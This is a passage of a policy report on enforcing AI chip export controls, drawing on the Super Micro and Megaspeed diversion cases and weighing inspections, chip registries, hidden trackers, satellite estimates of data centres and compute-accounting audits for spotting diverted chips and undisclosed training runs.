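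The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 9 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The plea establishes his guilt on those counts, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or the case against the other two men, Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *The Other Nvidia Romance With an Executive at a Company*.

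Super Micro is not a defendant. The company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). An investigation led by independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The company published few details. A federal grand jury has been seeking documents from it since June. Singapore is also investigating and has complained of limited cooperation, which Super Micro disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

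An earlier internal investigation shows how little a small sample can prove. Gerut reports that in 2024 Super Micro's investigators reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls or knew of any diversion. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. If 5% of the company's transactions had been part of the scheme and the investigators had picked 11 at random, they would have had a 43% chance of picking at least one of them.

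### What the visits to Megaspeed established

Inspectors can also find real servers without being able to establish whether chips have been diverted. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* puts Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia products at roughly $2 billion, citing a *New York Times* investigation. An Arabic account of the same investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, describes a BIS official's visit to Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and American officials worried that it might be shipped elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

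In October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company had visited Megaspeed's sites itself and found no evidence of chips going to China, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. He described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud business that complied with the export rules. But Jensen Huang later told the Senate that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks, and that Nvidia had put it on a no-sale list four months before Rizzo's statement.

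Both accounts can be true, because inspectors who do not see every machine can honestly report that they found nothing. A regulator who receives such a report should ask how many machines the inspectors tested, who chose those machines, and whether anyone refused the inspectors access.

American investigators suspect that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia served customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal at the time. They also suspect that Megaspeed sent some of the chips to China. Infobae relays a report that the Commerce Department's investigation passed to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials.

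Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that verifiable evidence does not support the claims against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It also says it cooperated with BIS's inspections. That claim does not contradict Jensen Huang's testimony, which was about Nvidia's checks. Singapore's authorities concluded that they had insufficient evidence of a crime by Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang. Their conclusion does not establish where the chips are.

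The official could have inspected the boxes better by recording their serial numbers, putting numbered tamper-evident seals on them, and returning without notice a month later. BIS could also have set a deadline for the chips' first location check. Neither measure would have shown who was renting the chips.

### Cameras and guided video

An inspector has to travel to the data centre, and the visit shows only what was there that day. Avellar and Grunewald propose three cheaper checks but do not give prices for them.

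| Check | Main costs | How an operator could stage it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | Travel and skilled staff; about $3,000 a visit by the IAPS estimate | Working decoys, a guided tour, hosts under false names |
| Fixed cameras | Equipment, installation and people to review the footage | Empty server cases, or a synthetic picture in place of the real one |
| Auditor-directed video | Staff time at both ends | Relabelled replicas, a different building, or synthetic video |
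| Request to return a chip | A central registry, shipping, a spare chip, and trained staff and storage at embassies | A relabelled chip, or a quick flight from the forbidden country |

Fixed cameras have a precedent in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material between visits. United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands.

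Avellar and Grunewald want each camera in a data centre to hold a cryptographic certificate that proves which device made the recording, and to be within view of another camera. The auditor would control the encrypted video stream. Laser scanners could add a second record of movement around the racks, so a cheat would have to fool both kinds of sensor. The IAEA's cameras are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a commercial model with certificates, but they could not confirm that it also records signed times and locations.

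A camera can show that nobody has removed a server, but not what is inside it. The operator could take out a server's eight GPUs while a maintenance screen blocks the camera's view, then put the case back. Cameras are therefore most useful after inspectors have confirmed in person that the servers are real, because the footage can show whether anyone has touched them since.

The Super Micro case gives some support for this. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, and the Justice Department published the pictures. The recording was valuable because it covered the hours before the inspection, whereas a video call during the inspection would have shown only labelled boxes.

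In an auditor-directed walkthrough, the operator's staff carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor might ask them to show a particular rack, open a server, or hold up a code that nobody could have known in advance. These unpredictable requests are mainly a defence against recorded or AI-generated video, and they may become less effective as live video generation improves. They don't protect against physical replicas unless the auditor also asks for a power-on test.

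The auditor also cannot easily tell which building the staff are in. It would help if the staff filmed their walk in from the street without a cut. Signed location data from the camera would also help, though Avellar and Grunewald accept that a determined adversary could forge it. A video call suits an operator with a good record whose chips have missed a location check, perhaps because of a network fault. If BIS already suspects the buyer, a call would be a poor substitute for a visit.

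### Sending a chip to the embassy

The third proposal is to have owners send chips in for inspection instead of having inspectors visit the data centre. BIS would pick a serial number at random from a chip registry, a central record of who owns each chip and where it should be. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to get that chip by established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and lending the owner a spare chip while the original is away.

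They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, the imaginary hall of 10,000 chips would need about 45 replacements a year. For a 95% chance of detecting that 5% of the chips were missing, BIS would have to request 59 of them, which would more than double the hall's normal replacements. The burden is small only if BIS spreads its requests across many sites, but then it learns little about each site.

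Some newer systems also mount several GPUs and processors on one board, so their owner could not remove a single chip and would have to send the whole board.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, which seems generous for chips in southern China. Shenzhen is about four hours by air from Kuala Lumpur. If 5% of the chips were in Shenzhen and BIS asked for 59, about three of the requested chips would be there. A smuggler with 48 hours' notice could have someone fly back with those three and hand them to a courier in Malaysia. A 24-hour deadline would make this harder but perhaps not impossible. Weekly requests would also make it harder, as would requiring each chip to respond to a nearby landmark server within minutes of the request, before anyone unplugged it.

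The operator could instead put the missing chip's serial number on another chip, or send a replica. Embassy staff would need training to recognise either. Switching the chip on in a compatible server and obtaining a signed reply would be more reliable than having trained staff look at it, but the server would add to the cost.

### Are 70 inspections a month enough?

Grunewald estimates that a full programme would need about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips to have a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that inspectors visited larger sites more often. These 840 inspections a year would cost about $2.5 million, or just under $3,000 each. The annual total is 0.005% of what the chips cost to buy.

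The estimate works well if the chips are in large data centres. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 100 sites of 10,000. In six months, inspectors make 420 visits, an average of 4.2 per site. Even if they pick a site at random each time, about 98.5% of the sites receive at least one visit. To detect a diversion at one site with 95% probability, inspectors must have about a 71% chance of noticing it each time they visit that site. If 5% of the site's servers are dummies, they need 25 power-on tests per visit, or about 250 label checks if nine in ten dummies pass the label check.

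If the same million chips were spread across 1,000 sites with 1,000 chips each, the 420 visits could reach at most 42% of the sites in six months. The 95% figure therefore depends on most of the chips being in a few places, which may well be true.

Even then, the average can be high while most small sites go unvisited. Suppose 40 large sites hold 950,000 of the chips and 1,000 small sites hold the other 50,000. Inspectors could make 300 of their visits to the large sites and 120 to the small ones. If every visit found whatever was missing, the diversion of a randomly chosen chip would have about a 95.6% chance of being detected within six months. But 88% of the small sites would not have been visited. Smugglers do not divert chips at random, and a broker who knew the schedule would set up a small site. Some of the visits should therefore go to small buyers with no history, even though this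 lowers the average.

The price of $3,000 a visit looks low. Two local auditors could probably travel to a site, read labels for a day and write a report for that amount, but unpacking and powering up 25 servers would take longer, and so would a trip to a country where the firm has no office. Grunewald describes the costs as an upper bound because auditors would find cheaper methods, but thorough visits could easily cost more than he assumes. His main conclusion still holds, because at $10,000 a visit the programme would cost $8.4 million a year per million chips, which is less than 0.02% of the purchase price.

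Finding enough inspectors could be harder than finding the money. Planned American production for 2026 is roughly 6.9 million chips, according to the Institute for Progress estimate cited earlier. If all of them went abroad, the programme would need about 5,800 visits a year, roughly three times as many as BIS made in fiscal year 2025 for all controlled goods. This is why Grunewald wants private auditors to do the work. A later section discusses who would accredit and pay them.

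### The lesson of Iraq

All of these checks begin with a list of declared chips or sites, so they can miss anything left off the list. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the IAEA relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities that governments had declared, and these inspections failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to the inspection method. The agency later adopted what it calls a state-level approach, in which it plans inspections based on everything it knows about a country's nuclear capabilities.

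An export inspector could work in a similar way. The Los Angeles Times reports, from Singapore's corporate records, that Megaspeed's total assets rose roughly 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. That growth is a good reason to send an inspector and ask where all the equipment went, though a rack inspection would not reveal the growth itself.

Chips are also easier to hide than a nuclear plant. If the Malaysian operator had 2,000 undeclared chips, they would fit in 250 servers, and the chips alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts. Inspectors allowed only into the licensed halls could miss them in the next room, so the licence should give access to the whole site. If the operator keeps them in a rented building across town, inspectors will need other evidence that the building exists.

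## Finding chips and data centres missing from the records

Evidence of a hidden building must come from someone other than its operator. Landmark servers, inspectors and Fleet Intelligence check only chips that someone has listed or enrolled, so the Malaysian operator that declared 10,000 of its 12,000 chips can pass all these checks. To find the other 2,000, investigators can trace chips from the factory until someone cannot account for them, or look for the building, its cooling equipment and its electricity supply.

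### From the factory to the rack

Records should be good near the factory, because few companies make the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, the sensitive nuclear goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The contract manufacturer wants payment for every chip it delivers, and the designer does not want to pay for chips that never arrived, so their books should agree.

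Nvidia sells some AI chips directly to the companies that will use them, some to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, there are only a few major distributors, but they sell mostly to many small resellers around the world.

| Step | Who records it | Who else records it | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Contract manufacturer | Chip designer | Gives a count, but no final location |
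| Sale to a server builder | Chip designer | Server builder | Does not show who buys the server |
| Sale to a reseller | Distributor | Reseller | The reseller may be a front |
| Export | Exporter or its freight forwarder | Carrier, and customs in the importing country | They may copy the exporter's description |
| Arrival at the data centre | Carrier | Operator | The carrier sees boxes, not chips |
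| Chips in the racks today | Operator | Usually nobody | The operator can leave chips out |

Regulators most need the last of these records, which normally depends on the operator alone. One BIS programme, for Data Center Validated End Users, required its members to keep inventory logs. The November 2026 rule removed that authorisation (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026) but added other reporting requirements (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026), so BIS may still receive some of this information in another form.

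Two matching records are good evidence only if the parties behind them have separate information and interests. A carrier usually takes the description of the goods from the shipper, so an invoice, an air waybill and a customs filing that agree may be one statement copied three times. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how, according to prosecutors, smugglers exploited this. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not then require a licence. In a Houston case, a warehouse allegedly removed Nvidia's markings and relabelled the goods with a nonexistent brand. Prosecutors also say that when Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, its inspectors were looking at dummies.

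Avellar and Grunewald propose that an auditor trace a random sample of chips through the whole chain. The auditor would compare the export licence with the invoice, purchase order and customs filing, and then match those with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. They rate this method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge papers or hide behind complicated ownership. They would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. Once a foreign reseller owns a chip, an auditor may need that company's records and its government's cooperation. The reseller is still liable under American law, but Nvidia and the server builders are not, unless they knew of the planned diversion. (They cannot avoid liability by ignoring warning signs.)

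Auditors should sample chips from the seller's records rather than the operator's inventory. Any chip on the inventory will have a complete trail, because the operator chose to list it. If the seller's records show 12,000 chips and the operator declared 10,000, each random draw has a one-in-six chance of picking an undeclared chip, and 17 draws have a 95% chance of picking at least one.

National sales figures are too crude for finding missing chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1% of the chips are used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. The gap is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but anyone using Nvidia's accounts to locate chips would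 put roughly a fifth of them in the wrong country.

### What a chip registry would add

A chip registry would track every chip from the day it left the factory. Belfield proposes one as the first phase of a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that regulate advanced AI to an agreed standard could import the best chips. Later phases would add chain-of-custody records and random audits.

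The registry's main benefit is that someone has to account for every chip. If the Malaysian operator bought its extra 2,000 chips under its own name, the registry would show 12,000 chips against a declaration of 10,000. If it bought them through a shell company, that company would have to produce 2,000 chips or explain where they went. Investigators would get the missing serial numbers and the name of the last company to accept them, but not the location of the hidden building. Comparing total production with total declarations would be much less useful, because a 1% error in planned American production for 2026 would be about 69,000 chips.

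Keeping the registry's entries up to date would be harder than creating them. For a resale, the registry could require both parties to confirm the transfer and hold the seller responsible until the buyer confirms. This would require a change in the law, since sellers are not normally responsible for what happens after a sale.

For each repair, the records would have to list the faulty chip, its replacement, and a date by which the faulty chip must be returned or sent to a recycler. A workshop can move a working GPU to another circuit board with a different label, so the entry should identify the chip by the key inside it. Nvidia's own repair service offers little help in finding diverted chips. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company does not support or repair restricted products.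 This gives owners of smuggled chips a good reason to take them elsewhere for repair.

Scrapping records are the easiest entries to abuse, so the registry could require a receipt from an approved recycler, who would check each chip before crushing it. The registry could also keep the chip's public key on a watch list. If a chip recorded as destroyed later signed a challenge, the registry would detect the false entry, though a smuggler could avoid this by never letting the chip answer.

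Nvidia is the obvious company to start a registry, since it already has the list of keys. Rizzo also said that Nvidia's export-control system tracks all GPU transactions, including second-hand sales, which is hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's later testimony that the company sees very little beyond its direct customers. BIS can see American export filings, which the government keeps confidential for commercial and security reasons, but they do not cover a resale within Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a secure platform through which accredited auditors could see the filings. If BIS kept the registry and an auditor compared it with the books of Nvidia, the server builders and the data centres, no single company could remove a chip from the registry unnoticed.

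Host governments could fill in the last step. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some parties had rented space in data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. He did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or accept inspections. Without those, Malaysia's record would be one more that relies on operators' own declarations.

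The duty to declare GPUs will apply only to those under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Many data centres rent space to companies that bring their own servers, so the building's owner may not know who uses them. The government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027.

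Any new registry would also have to cover chips already sold. Nvidia's production records could supply their serial numbers, but most would enter the registry without a confirmed location, and some of those would already be in China. Owners would need a deadline for declaring their chips, followed by checks on a sample.

### Tracking devices in the boxes

American authorities have reportedly hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to follow them on their way to the buyer, before the chips can respond to a challenge. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) carries the original Reuters report, which relies on unnamed sources. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities used trackers only in selected shipments under investigation. Five people in the server trade said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell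 and Super Micro servers.

A 2024 shipment of Dell servers reportedly had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. The sources said BIS is typically involved in such tracking, and sometimes Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. Dell said it was not aware of any such government tracking programme, Super Micro declined to comment, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

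A hidden tracker works without a list from the buyer and doesn't rely on any function of the chip. It can show within days that a box has left Malaysia, whereas the deadline for the first location check may be months away. But it reports its own location, not the chip's, and smugglers know that trackers are used. One source had seen images and videos of resellers removing trackers, some as big as a smartphone. A broker who unpacks every server could leave the trackers in a Malaysian warehouse and ship the servers without them.

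Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025) also describes the trackers as a way of building cases against smugglers. Officials could also place trackers at random to estimate how many shipments are diverted. If they put a tracker in one box in 50, a broker who forwarded 100 boxes would have an 87% chance of handling at least one tracked box. Nobody has published how often the authorities use trackers or how many diversions they have found.

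### Estimating a data centre from outside

The other approach is to look for the data centre. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of large data centres and argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that they are hard to hide because their chips need huge cooling machines.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it works. Researchers pick up leads from news, company announcements, social media and other databases, and then study satellite images. They look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse. Local permits can give the number and size of the generators. The researchers then count the cooling units and calculate:

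IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can use, excluding the cooling system. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. It uses a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow equivalent to about 212 megawatts.

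That is one of two cases in which Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity, and it calls both estimates near-perfect. Where Epoch had another reference figure, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch tuned the model on these reference data, so its estimates may be worse for a new site. Epoch says that about 80% of its power estimates in general fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

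Larger errors happen when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A 30% error would have been much harder to notice. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

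Epoch AI says that low-resolution images are available about every three days, weather permitting, but the high-resolution images needed to count fans are available only sporadically.

Outsiders can repeat Epoch's calculations more easily than its analysis of satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but does not publish it. A regulator could test either organisation by asking it to estimate the power of several sites for which the regulator already had the figures.

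### Colossus 2 and the company's own figures

The best public comparison involves Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Musk announced early in 2026 that it had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch's satellite analysis found only about 350 megawatts of cooling.

SpaceX later disclosed figures in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches these figures to its images. By Epoch's reading, the site was running only its first cluster of about 110,000 chips in January, with 239 megawatts of IT power. Epoch's estimate was therefore much closer than Musk's claim.

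For June 2026, Epoch gives 946 megawatts, the figure it still used in November. This estimate is not fully independent, because Epoch took about 830 megawatts of server power from the clusters in the company's filing and added 14% for networking and other equipment. Epoch also calculated about 850 megawatts from the cooling equipment and 900 from the power supply. These results are within about 10% of the company's figure, which is good, but Epoch does not describe a blind test. The images were most useful for checking that an expansion described in the filing had been built.

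### How many chips fit inside the error

To turn power into a number of chips, an analyst divides the site's IT power by the IT power per chip. SpaceX reported about 210 megawatts for the 110,000 chips in the first cluster, or 1.9 kilowatts each including their share of the server. Epoch's 14% for other equipment brings this to about 2.2 kilowatts, so:

946,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.2 kilowatts per chip ≈ 430,000 chips

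This is close to the filing's total of at least 440,000, as expected, since both numbers come largely from the same document. For a site without such a disclosure, Epoch's usual error of a factor of 1.4 either way would give a range of 676 to 1,324 megawatts, or about 307,000 to 602,000 chips. One estimate in five would be off by more than this factor. Even within the range, an operator could declare 430,000 chips and have 170,000 more without contradicting the estimate.

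The type of chip adds more uncertainty. A B200 rated at 1,000 watts would need 1.74 kilowatts under Epoch's combined multiplier of 1.74 for servers and other equipment. If the site used these chips, the same 946 megawatts would support about 544,000 of them.

Even the gap between 850 and 946 megawatts could power about 44,000 chips, more than four times as many as the imaginary Malaysian data centre is licensed to have. Satellite estimates can therefore expose a company that claims one gigawatt and has a third of it, but not one that leaves a few thousand chips off its inventory. Because they measure power capacity, they also miss chips still in boxes.

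Electricity meters are more precise. The power company also has its own reasons to measure accurately, and Malaysia plans to bill data centres for capacity they reserve but do not use. But Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, considers it "virtually impossible" to count accelerators from power use alone. Using Epoch's power allowances, 10,000 H200s would need about 12 megawatts of IT power, and another 2,000 would need 2.4 megawatts. An operator could hide the extra 2,000 by running all 12,000 chips a little below full power. A meter reading above the maximum for the declared chips would be suspicious, but a lower reading would do little to rule out undeclared chips.

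### Sites too small to notice

Epoch's coverage is growing quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used public data, covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. By 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its data-centre database covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It calculates this share by comparing its sites with total chip sales. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has mapped, rather than secret ones, so a site's absence from the database is no reason to suspect its owner.

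According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a site normally needs to reach roughly 100 megawatts of IT power when complete to be included, though Epoch accepts smaller sites outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China, has computing capacity equivalent to about 78,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

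BIS's new rule concerns much smaller amounts. Its threshold for remote access by Chinese companies is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The table compares that threshold with larger clusters, using Epoch's allowances.

| Undeclared cluster | Approximate IT power | Most likely way to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
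| 750 H100s | 0.9 megawatts | Sales records or an informant |
| 2,000 H200s | 2.4 megawatts | A chip registry, or a search of the whole site |
| 10,000 H200s | 12 megawatts | Import records and the electricity connection |
| 45,000 chips like those in Colossus 2 | 100 megawatts | Satellite images and permits |

An undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips could easily escape a satellite search, because its power draw of 12 megawatts is well below Epoch's usual threshold and the chips could share a building with ordinary servers. Even a 100-megawatt cluster would be found only if somebody looked in the right area and recognised the equipment.

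Dispersing chips makes them harder to find. An owner could split 100,000 H100s among 20 buildings, each holding 5,000 chips and needing only about 6 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about this size could together carry out a large training run if developers get better at dividing the work between distant data centres. They would therefore concentrate on tracking chips and their supply chain instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and a technician who installed the servers may well know more about a site than satellite images can show.

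Splitting a cluster across linked data centres does not necessarily avoid the BIS threshold, which can apply to them together, but it makes the cluster much harder to see from above. Investigators would need a registry or sales records to identify the company that last held the missing chips, and could then ask for its leases and electricity bills.

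## Counting the computing work and identifying its users

Even if investigators account for all 12,000 chips in Malaysia, their operator can break the rules without moving any of them. Suppose a company registered in Singapore, with a parent company in Shanghai, rents 10,000 of the chips for three months. It could train a large AI model without any regulator knowing, while every chip still responds to the landmark server on time and every serial number matches.

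To catch this, a regulator has to know how much work the chips did and for whom. Cloud companies already keep most of the necessary records, because they need them to run their machines and bill their customers.

### The accounting formula

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing work that cloud companies supply. For each customer, the cloud company would multiply four numbers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

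Accelerators are AI chips. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Suppose the tenant's 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU requires developers to notify it of a model.

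If somebody enters 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the total falls below the threshold, to about 7.8 × 10²⁴. The tenant could also stay below the threshold without false figures by splitting the run evenly across four cloud companies. Each would truthfully report 7.8 × 10²⁴, and the run would be detected only if somebody added up the four reports.

### Who records each number

| Input | Who records it | Second record that could expose a false figure | What an auditor needs to see |
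| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of accelerators | The operator's scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to machines | Invoices; network logs showing which servers exchanged data | Scheduler logs, the inventory and a sample of racks |
| Active seconds | The scheduler | Invoices, payments and power readings | Start and stop times, matched to bank payments |
| Peak FLOP per second | The chip's designer, for each number format | Attestation of the chip model; the training code | The chip models and the number format used |
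| Utilisation | The operator's monitoring software or the developer's training program | Power readings; the size of the model and its training data | Raw readings, or enough detail to recalculate the total |

Bills are a good check on how many chips a customer used and for how long, because the customer does not want to pay for hours it never used and the cloud company wants payment for every hour it supplied. Using ten thousand chips for 90 days comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, or about $43 million at an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the cloud company compare its job records with the hours it billed. That would catch mistakes, but both figures come from the same company, so an auditor should also get the payment records from the bank or the customer. If the developer owns the data centre, there is no rental bill, and the electricity company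 may hold the only outside record.

A rental bill is usually the same whether the chips are busy or idle, so it is little help in estimating utilisation. The term is also ambiguous, because monitoring tools often report utilisation as the share of time in which a chip was running any program, rather than the share of its peak arithmetic that it performed. The first figure can be 100% when the second is 40%, and an operator who mistakenly put the first into the formula would overstate the work by a factor of 2.5.

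Power readings can reveal when an operator has greatly understated its computing work. If 10,000 H100s drew close to their full 7 megawatts for 90 days, the operator would have to explain a claim of 10% utilisation. The claim could still be true, because chips running AI models for users can spend much of their time and power moving data. High power use is therefore a reason to ask for more records.

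A better check estimates the computing work from the model's size and the amount of training data. Training usually takes about six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) that the model learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 13 trillion tokens, needs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer reported 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be enough for only 3.25 trillion tokens, and an auditor could compare that number with the size of the training files. The rule needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

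Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million H100-hours. At full speed, the chips could have done about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the implied utilisation is about 35%. Meta measured 38% to 43% during the main training stage, and interruptions and later stages could easily account for the difference. The two results support each other, but Meta supplied all the numbers, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if a cloud company had supplied the chip-hours.

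Where nobody can measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest multiplying the billed hours by a default utilisation figure. A regulator could set this default fairly high, say 50%, and accept a lower figure only from operators who open their records. The tenant's run would then count as 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the tenant would gain nothing by underreporting. Some honest companies with inefficient software would be overcounted until they produced better evidence.

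Even a correct total for a customer gives only an upper limit on training, because it may also include other work, such as running a chatbot. Network logs can narrow the estimate. O'Gara and colleagues note that training the most advanced systems requires very fast communication between chips, so information about which chips are connected can help test a developer's claims. Ten thousand chips exchanging data in sync for weeks is much more typical of one training run than of running a chatbot.

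### Adding up the parts

Avellar and Grunewald recognise that customers could split their work between cloud companies. They suggest a platform where the companies would share information, as banks do to detect fraud. The companies would also report each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

The reporting threshold would have to be much lower than the legal limit. If cloud companies reported only customers above 10²⁵ FLOP, none of the four quarters of the tenant's run would appear in the reports. With a threshold of 10²⁴, the tenant would have to divide the same run between at least 32 accounts to avoid being reported. The regulator should also keep a running total for each customer, because a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP from mid-May to mid-August would put about 8 × 10²⁴ in each half-year, both below 10²⁵.

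Running one training job on four distant sites at once is technically difficult and leaves traces. A copy of a model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, and sending one every hour would need a steady 1.8 gigabits per second. The tenant could instead use the sites in turn, training for three weeks with one cloud company, saving its work, and carrying on with the next. This needs only three transfers, which would be easy to miss among ordinary traffic.

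The tenant could also open each account through a different shell company. The four totals can then be added up only if somebody discovers that the companies have the same owner, so the count's accuracy depends on the identity checks. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium.

### Honest totals that differ

Two careful accountants can also get different totals for the same run, partly because of the number format. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. If the tenant trained in 8-bit format and still reached 40% of the higher peak, the run would come to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An accountant who combined the peak speed for one format with the utilisation for the other would be wrong by a factor of two. Chip makers also advertise an even higher speed that applies only when the chip can skip certain zeros,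 which most training runs can't use.

Failed runs can also make the cloud company's count differ from the developer's. Suppose the developer trains for 30 days, finds a fault, discards everything and starts again, finishing 90 days later. The discarded work alone comes to about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cloud company should count all 120 days, because it supplied them, but the developer could reasonably count only the 90 days that went into the finished model. A regulator comparing the two figures needs to know about the failed run, or it may suspect fraud.

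Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that another model has generated. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters would use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens. If the main training run used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting the synthetic data would bring the total above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, the total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before release as well as the main run. The recitals do not mention failed runs.

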